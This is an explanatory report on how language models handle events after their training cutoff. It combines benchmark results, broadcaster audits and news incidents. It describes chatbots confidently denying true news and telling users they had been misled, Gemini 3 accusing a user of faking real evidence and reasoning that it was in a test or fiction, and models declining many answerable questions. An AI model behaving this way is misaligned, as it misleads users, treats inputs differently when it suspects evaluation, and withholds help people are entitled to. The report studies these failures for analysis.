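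Some of these facts are easy to guess. Repeating last month's figure gives the right option for 47% of the numerical questions, so Qian and colleagues excluded those questions from the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. This left 1,340 "controlled" facts, on which random guessing scores about 27%.

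| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know | Correct when it claims not to know | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly and claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts. The gap between what it knew and what it claimed to know is smaller than these figures suggest. The detailed results imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, and some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If it either knew a fact or guessed at random, a score of 76% means that it knew about 67%.

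That still leaves a gap of more than 20 points, which chance can't explain. Among the controlled facts GPT-5 claimed not to know, it got 75% right for those from before its knowledge ran out and 33% for those from after. The gap is largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer 5% of the time. This may be partly reasonable, because recognising Intel's closing price among four options is easier than recalling it to the cent. When GPT-5 did say it knew a value, it was right 95% of the time.

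Two small Qwen models made the opposite error. They claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but got only 36% or 37% of the controlled ones right.

For a user asking about recent events, it matters more when a model stops claiming to know about them. Qian and colleagues date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level, and the end of its claims to the last quarter in which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015–2020. The two dates are the same for GPT-5 and a quarter apart for two other models. Meta's Llama 3.3 continues to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its knowledge ends. With a looser threshold, Llama's gap is still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six, so the smaller gaps are less certain.

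Llama 3.3's gap may be specific to financial figures. Pęzik and colleagues found that its accuracy on news questions first dropped in February 2023, the same quarter in which its claims to know share prices end in FinDendro. Those claims may depend on how familiar the model is with the period in general. This would explain the long gap, though neither study tests it. A model could then be roughly right about its cutoff but wrong about whether it knows a particular fact.

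### Declaring a different date

FinDendro's last prompt tells the model to assume that today is the last day of the month before the fact in question, and to predict the value. When asked for a prediction without a date, GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge in 39% of cases. With the date, this fell to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, and their accuracy also barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, claiming knowledge more often with the date (46%) than without it (37%).

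A model told to answer as of a past date is following its instructions when it denies knowing the next month's price, since nobody could have known it then. But its answer still draws on what happened later, which is a problem for a backtest. GPT-5, for example, "predicted" Intel's closing price for January 2021 as $55.51, which was exactly right. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) also found that knowledge of later events leaks into tasks set on a past date, and *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports limits to how well a prompt can simulate an earlier cutoff.

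Operators of ageing models need to do the opposite and move the date forward. FinDendro doesn't test this, but its result is consistent with the experiments on the current year. A date in the prompt readily changes what a model states about time and its own knowledge, but has much less effect on what it learned in pretraining. At best, moving the date forward makes the model more cautious.

### Refusals after the cutoff

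Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues tested models on news questions, refusal rates for events after the last drop in each model's accuracy ranged from 13% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 99% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 32% of these questions, so it tried to answer most of them despite having almost no information about the events.

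Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models refuse less. This holds within the Gemma 3 family, where the larger version refused 46% of the time, but not in general. Mistral's small Ministral 8B refused 92% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 97%. Post-training probably matters more than size.

A high refusal rate also has a drawback. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024, but also 47% of those from the preceding 22 months, many of which it might have been able to answer. More recent models show the same problem. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026, a period that begins before the models' measured cutoffs and ends after them.

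| Model | Declines when allowed to | Correct when it chooses to answer | Correct when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.4% | 98.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.4% | 75.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.6% | 69.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 57.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |

With four options, random guessing scores 25%. GPT-6 Astra's score when forced to answer suggests that it could answer about 38% of the questions without guessing, but it answered fewer than 4% when it could decline. Terra answered ten times as many and got 17% of all the questions wrong. The better policy depends on the use. An assistant that can search loses little by declining to answer from memory, but one that can't search may fail to give the user information they need.

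Refusal also depends on the model recognising that a question concerns recent events. Pęzik and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 indirectly, without mentioning a date, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical attention. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not warn that they might be out of date. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff.

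### What knowing a cutoff would require

To judge whether an answer is still accurate, a model needs to know when its knowledge ends, what today's date is, and how much usually changes in between.

Developers can supply a model's cutoff date in post-training or in the system prompt, though the stated date is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues found that the measured cutoff matched the stated one for Claude Haiku 5.5 but was two months later for GPT-6 Astra. Even an accurate date is an average over subjects, as Llama 3.3's results on finance and news show.

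A model has to get the current date from the prompt or a clock. If neither is available, its best guess is some time after the cutoff, because people only use a model after its training has ended. OLMo 2 doesn't account for this delay, and the year it states matches the most common year in its fine-tuning data.

The third differs from fact to fact. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a fact as drifted if the right answer today differs from the right answer at the model's cutoff. If facts of some type last d years on average and change at a constant rate, the chance that one has not changed after t years is

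P(unchanged) = e^(−t/d)

If a model's knowledge is 21 months old (t = 1.75), a post that people hold for four years on average has about a 65% chance of still being held by the same person. Something that changes every 50 years on average has a 97% chance of being unchanged. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) makes the same point about information a model has already looked up. A stock price may be stale within seconds, while a list of United Nations members can stay valid for years.

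Researchers have worked on this third requirement for several years. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained models on text along with its date. This improved the models' recall of facts from the training period and made their confidence about later periods more accurate. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes a system that predicts how long a fact will stay true, such as two years for someone's job as a judge on a television talent show. ChatGPT at the time warned users that an answer might have changed but gave no estimate of how likely that was.

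Such estimates still assume that the world will keep changing at the same rate as in the past. They are based mostly on ordinary years, so in a crisis they will make old answers look more reliable than they are.

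## How have AI systems responded to news of unprecedented events?

The evidence from real events comes from journalists who questioned chatbots within hours of the news, from users who published their conversations, and from a few audits by broadcasters and fact-checkers. Faced with a true report of a post-cutoff event, the models in these records did one of four things:

- denied the event, telling the user that it hadn't happened
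- treated the report as fiction, a simulation or a test
- silently assumed the old state of affairs, for example by naming a leader who had left office
- accepted the report after checking it, usually with a web search

The response a user gets depends partly on how the question is worded. A model asked who is running for president can give an outdated name without mentioning the news, but if asked whether a candidate has withdrawn, it has to confirm or deny it. Some chatbots also decline to answer because the company has blocked the topic, which hides how the model would otherwise respond.

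### The US election campaign of July 2024

A gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on 13 July 2024, and President Joe Biden withdrew from the election eight days later. The Washington Post asked popular chatbots about both events. The results in the table come from the NZ Herald, which republished the Post's article, except for Meta AI's first answer, which comes from Futurism.

| Chatbot | Event | First answer | Later answer |
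|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Shooting | No assassination attempt (five hours after the rally) | Accurate by the next day |
| ChatGPT | Withdrawal | Biden still running (immediately afterwards) | Correct an hour later |
| Perplexity | Shooting | No reports of anyone shot (hours after the rally) | Correct later that day |
| Copilot | Withdrawal | Correct almost immediately | No retry needed |
| Meta AI | Shooting | Nothing credible about an attempt (five hours after the rally) | Meta changed the replies |

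After the shooting, ChatGPT called rumours of an assassination attempt misinformation, according to Futurism. Perplexity, which searches the web, gave accurate details of the incident, with links, but said in the same reply that no one was injured. It had evidently found some reports, so a lack of access to the news can't explain the mistake, though the earliest reports may have been unclear about who was hurt.

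Perplexity also gave outdated answers. On 21 July, the day Biden withdrew, it still listed him when asked who was running for president, though it did not deny that he had withdrawn. Four days earlier it had wrongly answered that Biden did not have Covid, but added that the health of public figures can change rapidly, which at least gave the user a reason to check.

The later answers in the table suggest that the chatbots' errors didn't last long, but a BGR reporter still got outdated answers from ChatGPT. A full day after Biden withdrew, it said he was still running, and a week after Trump was shot, it said he hadn't been. The Post had received correct answers from the same product within an hour of one event and a day of the other. The two testers may have used different versions, or the answers may have varied between conversations. Either way, one correct retry doesn't show that a company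 has fixed the problem for everyone.

Meta tried to prevent wrong answers about the assassination attempt on Donald Trump by blocking the topic. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global policy, explained in a public statement that Meta had programmed its chatbot to give a generic reply because early reports of such events are often confused or false (*Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, 2024). In a small number of cases, the chatbot still said the attempt hadn't happened. Cercone and Swann reported in *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information?* (2024) that some users concluded Meta was hiding the news for political reasons.

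One of the examples that caused this anger came from a newspaper's odd question to Meta AI. The newspaper asked whether the "assassination" was fictional, although there had only been an attempt. A reporter for Gizmodo's *Trump Supporters Say Big Tech Is Censoring News* asked whether the assassination attempt was real and got a correct account of the shooting. The wording may not explain the different answers, because Meta may have updated the replies by then.

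### Outdated answers in a broadcasters' audit

An outdated answer is harder to notice than a denial because it doesn't mention the news the model has missed. The most detailed evidence on outdated answers comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

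Reviewers found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. The EBU lists outdated information among the most common problems, but the 20% also includes invented facts and altered quotations, so the share of seriously outdated answers must be lower.

One of the 30 questions was "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him in May, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis in at least one answer at the end of May. One Copilot reply named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. The journalists found similar errors about heads of government. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of its part in the audit, cites an answer naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

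None of these changes, such as a pope's death or a chancellor's election defeat, was unprecedented. The chatbots could have found each of them with a single search. Some did search and still gave an outdated answer. In May 2025, Gemini described Trump's second term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. In other cases the source was old. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited an article from 2006.

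The audit also found denials of a stranger event. In June 2024, the NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station for a planned eight-day stay. Their spacecraft malfunctioned, and they stayed for more than nine months. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they hadn't been and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP got a very similar answer in Portuguese. Such denials were still the exception. Only 16% of all answers to the question had significant problems other than sourcing, one of the lowest rates in the audit. The rate was 47%, the second highest, for a question about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, where the information had changed rapidly.

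The EBU had to settle the questions well in advance so that the broadcasters could coordinate. The questions were therefore less likely to cover developing stories, and the results probably understate how often chatbots fail in the first hours of a crisis.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 did not accept that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, got access to the model a day before its release on 18 November. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

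*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, includes Karpathy's own account. When he told Gemini that it was 2025, the model answered that he must be playing a trick. He then gave it articles, images and Wikipedia entries from that year. The model accused him of faking them all with generative AI and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google image results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as proof that AI had produced them too. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. With search on, the model looked up the date, accepted he had been right and, as Digital Watch reports, apologised.

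Gemini rejected the evidence Karpathy supplied but accepted similar evidence from search. This was partly reasonable, because a user can paste in a forged article much more easily than he can forge Google search results. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the prompt may have contradicted what he told the model. Still, Gemini invented signs of forgery in real documents, when a cautious model might reasonably have answered that it couldn't verify the date.

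### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Six weeks later, on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity about it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) both discuss the results.

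ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the event. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela and that Maduro remained free. The version Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the event. Perplexity objected to the premise of the question and flatly denied the invasion. It also answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was accurate because he had been president until that morning.

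Claude and Gemini reported the capture correctly. Both models had finished training well before January, so they must have got the news from search or another live source. ChatGPT and Perplexity could also search, and accurate reports were already online. The Tow Center, the Columbia University research institute behind the Columbia Journalism Review article, says ChatGPT failed because it didn't run a search when it needed one.

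Both denials came with an explanation of the user's supposed mistake. ChatGPT suggested sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or confusion between sanctions and military action. Perplexity suggested misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gemini's answer about the astronauts had also listed possible reasons for the user's confusion. Columbia Journalism Review argues that such replies can persuade people who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them. A plain "I don't know" or an outdated name wouldn't have this effect.

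ChatGPT did better on later attempts. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, tried it a couple of hours after Barrett and found that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. On the same day, Republic World (2026) published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok, most of which gave accurate answers. These retries don't show why the answers improved. OpenAI may have stepped in, as Marcus believes, or ChatGPT may have searched the web when it hadn't before. Far more reports were also available by then.

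The problem continued for at least one user after that week. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument with ChatGPT over Maduro's capture and the New York politician Zohran Mamdani. It is a single conversation, so it can't show how common such disputes still were.

### Correct answers after mistaken reasoning

A model can give a correct final answer without treating the news as true. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and Google shows users a summary of Gemini's. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair (2025) compared these summaries with the final answers.

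Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model assumed that the real year was 2023 or 2024, took the date to be in the future and treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as fictional. Its reply gave ordinary editing suggestions, with no hint that it had taken the newsletter for fiction. In another conversation, after having the model search for recent AI news, Blair asked whether it was in an evaluation, and it reasoned that Gemini 3 itself did not exist.

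An outdated system prompt can't explain this case, so it probably doesn't fully explain Karpathy's either. His experience with search also isn't typical. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* mentions a programmer who saw Gemini doubt the date in a substantial share of coding sessions, sometimes even after it searched the web.

The same behaviour was still easy to find in February 2026. A user who asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War got the right name, Pete Hegseth. The model's reasoning, however, treated the search results as suspicious because they dated from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. It suggested that they were satire or came from an alternate reality.

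The user then asked about an episode of The Charlie Kirk Show that Vance had hosted from the White House, standing in for Kirk, a conservative activist who was assassinated in September 2025. The model decided that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It took the correct date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. It planned to answer as if the results were true, perhaps with a disclaimer. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as news.

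The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable, though it took a lot of time and text to reach them. A test that scores only final answers would count most of them as accepting the report. Marcus and Columbia Journalism Review describe only final answers in the Maduro test, so Gemini's correct reply may have come after similar reasoning.

This probably matters little when the user only wants a name. It could matter more when the model gives advice or acts for someone, since a model that believes it is in a fictional scenario may be less careful about the consequences. None of these examples tests whether it is less careful. Users also see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

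### Tests with false reports

The cases so far are all false rejections, in which a model judges a true report to be false or fictional. Most organisations that tested chatbots during the wars and political disputes of 2026 looked for false acceptance, in which a model judges a false report to be true.

AI systems have had mixed results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. In the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online, including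 some about wars. Several repeated the false claims, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction.

Neither result shows how the same chatbots would respond to a surprising report that was true. A system that denied everything surprising would get a perfect score on a test of only false stories, but it would also have denied Maduro's capture. To measure both false acceptances and false denials, a test would have to mix true and false reports that seem equally unlikely to a model with an old cutoff.

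Broader audits include real events but don't separate outdated answers from other mistakes. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. This figure isn't comparable with the EBU's 20%, which counts only significant problems and is based on different questions.

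### What a single prompt can prove

One denial is enough to show that a system can deny a true report. It doesn't show how often this happens, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and companies change them without notice. Suppose that all four chatbots in WIRED's test had the same 50% chance of denying Maduro's capture. Asking each of them once would give exactly two denials with probability

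(number of ways to choose 2 of 4) × (1/2)⁴ = 6/16 = 37.5%

So the result is quite compatible with no difference between the four systems. Claude and Gemini may well handle breaking news better than ChatGPT and Perplexity did in January, but this test can't establish that.

Showing that a system is reliable takes many more attempts. If it denies true reports with probability p, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 29. A tester would need 29 correct answers in a row, each in a separate conversation, to be reasonably confident that the denial rate is below 10%. By the time someone decides to run such a test in a crisis, the company may have changed the system.

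The published examples are also a biased sample, because people share conversations in which a chatbot insists that real news is fake and rarely share ones in which it answers correctly. Storyboard18 noted that many users replied to Karpathy with similar stories, which suggests that his experience wasn't unique but doesn't show how common it is. The EBU's audit doesn't have this bias, because the broadcasters chose the questions before they saw any answers.

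### Whether later models do better

The best comparison over time comes from the BBC, which rated 362 chatbot answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems, which include outdated answers, fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. ChatGPT and Perplexity, the two systems whose answers later denied Maduro's capture, showed no improvement in accuracy. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some of the chatbots between the two rounds, which may have hidden some progress.

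Over the same period, chatbots became more willing to answer. In the BBC's first round they refused 3% of the questions, and in the EBU's audit they refused 17 out of 3,113, or about 0.5%. The EBU also cites a NewsGuard test in which the share of questions chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. A chatbot that would once have refused to discuss an event now answers, and it may give correct information from a search or confidently deny that the event happened.

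Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, it gave more correct answers than any earlier model on a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. But when it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 88% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions were about general knowledge, but the result is consistent with a model that would explain away evidence that the year is 2025 rather than say it can't check the date.

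None of these tests includes the models released since September 2026. GPT-6 Astra readily declined questions in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which is encouraging because such a model seems less likely to insist that an event never happened. But those questions only asked for financial facts, and none gave the model a report that it might reject as implausible.

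## Why does a model disbelieve a true report?

Some doubt about surprising reports is reasonable. People tell chatbots things that aren't true because they are mistaken, joking, writing fiction or trying to trick the system, and a model without search can't check what they say. If a model accepted every claim in its prompt, anyone could convince it that a president had been captured when none had been. Doubt becomes a fault when it is stronger than the evidence justifies, and probability theory can help work out how strong it should be.

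### When more reports don't help

Suppose a prompt contains several news articles about a coup. Either the coup happened or everything in the prompt is fabricated. (If there was no coup and nobody made anything up, the articles would hardly exist, so that case can be left out.) Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event in light of the reports:

P(event | reports) = P(event) × P(reports | event) / [P(event) × P(reports | event) + P(fabricated) × P(reports | fabricated)]

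Say that, before reading, the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and fabrication has a probability of 1 in 100. If both explanations predict the reports equally well, the terms for the reports cancel, leaving

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

A tenth article, or a hundredth, doesn't change this result, because someone who fabricates one article can fabricate a hundred. The answer depends almost entirely on how common fabrication was thought to be at the start:

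| Prior probability that everything is fabricated | Probability of the event after the reports |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Two readers can therefore see the same articles, agree on how unlikely the coup was, and reach opposite conclusions without either reasoning incorrectly.

More reports help when their errors are independent. If each report is ten times as likely to appear when the event happened as when it didn't, four of them raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 50%, and six raise it to 99%. But one person may have made up the whole prompt, so errors in the reports it contains are not independent.

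Evidence that is hard to fake also helps a model recognise a true report. Suppose the model finds the news through a search, and a fabricator could have arranged this only one time in 1,000. The odds then move from 100 to 1 against the event to 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%. Gemini 3 therefore had some grounds for trusting search results over the articles that Andrej Karpathy pasted in.

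### Some shock is likely even if each one isn't

Assuming that both explanations predict the reports equally well favors the fabrication explanation, because someone who makes up news has many stories to choose from. If a fabricator picks at random from 1,000 equally unlikely stories, the chance of picking this particular coup is only 1 in 1,000. With the same priors as before, and a user who would certainly mention a real coup, the probability that the coup happened rises from 1% to 91%. If only one user in ten would mention it, the probability is 50%. Real fabricators don't choose at random, so the right answer probably lies between these results and the original 1%.

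What matters, then, is how often surprising reports are true, and true ones are more common than the odds of any single event suggest. Imagine 1,000 possible shocks, such as a coup in a particular country or the sudden death of a particular leader, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

For a model whose knowledge is 21 months old, the chance is 83%. Real shocks are not independent. One war can cause several other shocks, and this clustering makes a year with none more likely than the formula implies. Still, a model in service for a year or two will probably receive true reports of something to which it would have assigned a very low probability.

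This means that a surprising claim in a prompt is weak evidence that the prompt is fake, though it doesn't make any particular coup more probable. A language model may not do anything like this calculation, so experiments are needed to find out whether models doubt too much.

### Real papers that models flagged as invented

The clearest experiment on false rejection used academic references instead of news. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave language models references to machine-learning papers and asked them to label each one "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". Some references were real, and others contained altered details or described papers that don't exist.

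Most of the real papers in the main set of 1,119 references are from 2021 to 2023, before the models' cutoffs. A second set has 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 false references. The table gives the share of real papers that each model flagged as hallucinated, leaving out "uncertain" answers. Some cutoffs are estimated from release dates.

| Model | Cutoff | Flagged, 2021–2023 papers | Flagged, 2024–2025 papers |
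|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Eight of the twelve models in the study flagged well over half of the recent papers, so a flag from one of them carries almost no information. If 2% of references are invented, which Kim and colleagues consider a realistic rate for conference submissions, only about one in 40 of GPT-5.1's flags on recent papers would be correct.

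The overall figures understate the effect of the cutoff because some of the 2024 papers came out before it. GPT-5.1 flagged 56% of the papers from 2024 as fake and 99% of those from 2025. A new machine learning paper is not an implausible event, so implausibility can't explain these rejections. Apparently, not recognising a paper was enough for the model to reject it when the prompt had asked it to look for fakes.

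Kim and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-5.4, whose training data extends to August 2025, to see what a later cutoff changes. It flagged 28% of the 2024 papers and 57% of the 2025 ones. Some of the improvement over GPT-5.1 is unrelated to the cutoff, since GPT-5.4 also flagged fewer papers from 2021 to 2023 (23%, compared with 41%), which both models could have learned about in training. The 2024 result also shows that a model can reject papers from well within its training period.

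The two Claude models may have done well because they remembered the papers. Kim and colleagues checked this by giving models the titles and years of 150 recent papers and asking for the authors and venue. Opus 4.7 recalled 29% of them, but it had accepted 84% of the rest. It also caught 72% of the false references in the recent set, so it wasn't simply accepting everything. Sonnet 4.6 had accepted 87% of the papers it recalled and only half of the others, so memory helped it more. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and had flagged 92%. A model may recognise a title without being able to name the authors, so the result for Opus 4.7 is encouraging but doesn't rule out memory.

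Kim and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompt that the training data has a cutoff, without giving the date. In the same reminder, they told the model to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer than the cutoff or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

| Model | Recent real papers flagged, before and after reminder | "Uncertain" on recent references | "Uncertain" on older references |
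|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B stopped flagging real papers mainly because they stopped giving verdicts. Only Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent papers while still judging most older ones. For a user with breaking news, "uncertain" is a much better answer than a denial, but a model that is uncertain about everything isn't useful as a checker.

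Access to databases led models to reject more real papers. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references in the main set, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the real papers, up from 41%. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43% of real papers when it used a checking program that Kim and colleagues had written, up from 13% without it. The models tended to flag a paper as soon as one source had no match, although each database covers only part of the literature and new papers can take weeks or months to appear. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a paper only when it is missing from all the sources. A model that searches for news minutes after an event could make the same mistake, since a lack of reports so early is weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

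The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the models. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points, and the rate for Opus 4.7 on the main set rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, although the test hadn't changed. The task also encourages suspicion by asking the model to look for fabrications, which someone who mentions the news in conversation doesn't do.

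### The improbable and the impossible

A model might also reject a true report because it treats something very unlikely as impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 35 base models give higher probabilities to sentences about unlikely events than to sentences about impossible ones. It compared pairs that differ in one word, such as the unlikely "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the impossible "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake".

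The models did reasonably well when the possible word suited the context. In the hardest pairs, like this one, only the impossible word is related to the rest of the sentence. No model did better than chance on these, in either English or Mandarin. In a family of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any point in training, and the larger models tended to get worse.

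*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports more favourable results from 70 sets of phrases, such as "baking a cake inside" followed by "an oven", "an airfryer", "a freezer" or "a sigh". The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models clearly separated the probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical versions. In a model tracked through training, the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged later than the others. Unlike the hardest pairs in the other study, these phrases did not set relatedness against possibility, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

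A model may also represent the distinction internally even when it doesn't show in the model's word probabilities, which depend partly on how common a word is and how well it fits the topic. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal activations for pairs of sentences from two categories, such as improbable and impossible, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the space of activations. They then classified new pairs by checking which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with 2 billion or more weights, this method did at least as well as sentence probabilities, including on difficult pairs from the same source as Michaelov's English sentences.

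The sentences that Michaelov and colleagues tested describe objects that act like people, or cakes that bake in freezers, rather than news events. The capture of a president breaks no law of nature. If anything, the effect of related words should make a report of it seem more likely, because "president", "forces" and "captured" often appear together. The failures they found therefore do little to explain why a chatbot would deny the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They are better evidence that a model's word probabilities are a poor measure of what can happen.

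### Two fact-checking studies that disagree

Fact-checking tests are closer to news, but two studies from June 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 professionally fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was right about 72.6% of the claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% of those from after it. GPT-3.5 improved even more, from 66.1% to 79.8%. In *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), all seven models did worse on more recent claims than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's score fell from 70.1 to 48.7.

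The two studies use different measures. Saju and colleagues report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Yang and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true claims and false claims, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance.

Suppose 80 out of 100 claims are false and a program labels all 100 false without reading them. Its accuracy is 80%, but its correlation is 0 and its macro F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for false claims and 0 for true ones. GPT-4o's results on recent claims in RealFactBench are similar, with a macro F1 of 0.487 and a correlation of −0.022. Its correlation on the older claims was 0.405.

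Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims they suspect are false, so answering "false" by default may have raised the accuracy figures in the other study. Saju and colleagues also merged three of their five verdict labels ("false", "mostly false" and "partly false or misleading") into "false", which makes that default answer correct more often. If false claims made up a larger share of the recent material, accuracy would have risen even if the models knew nothing about the events. Saju and colleagues don't report the mix of true and false claims before and after the cutoff, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

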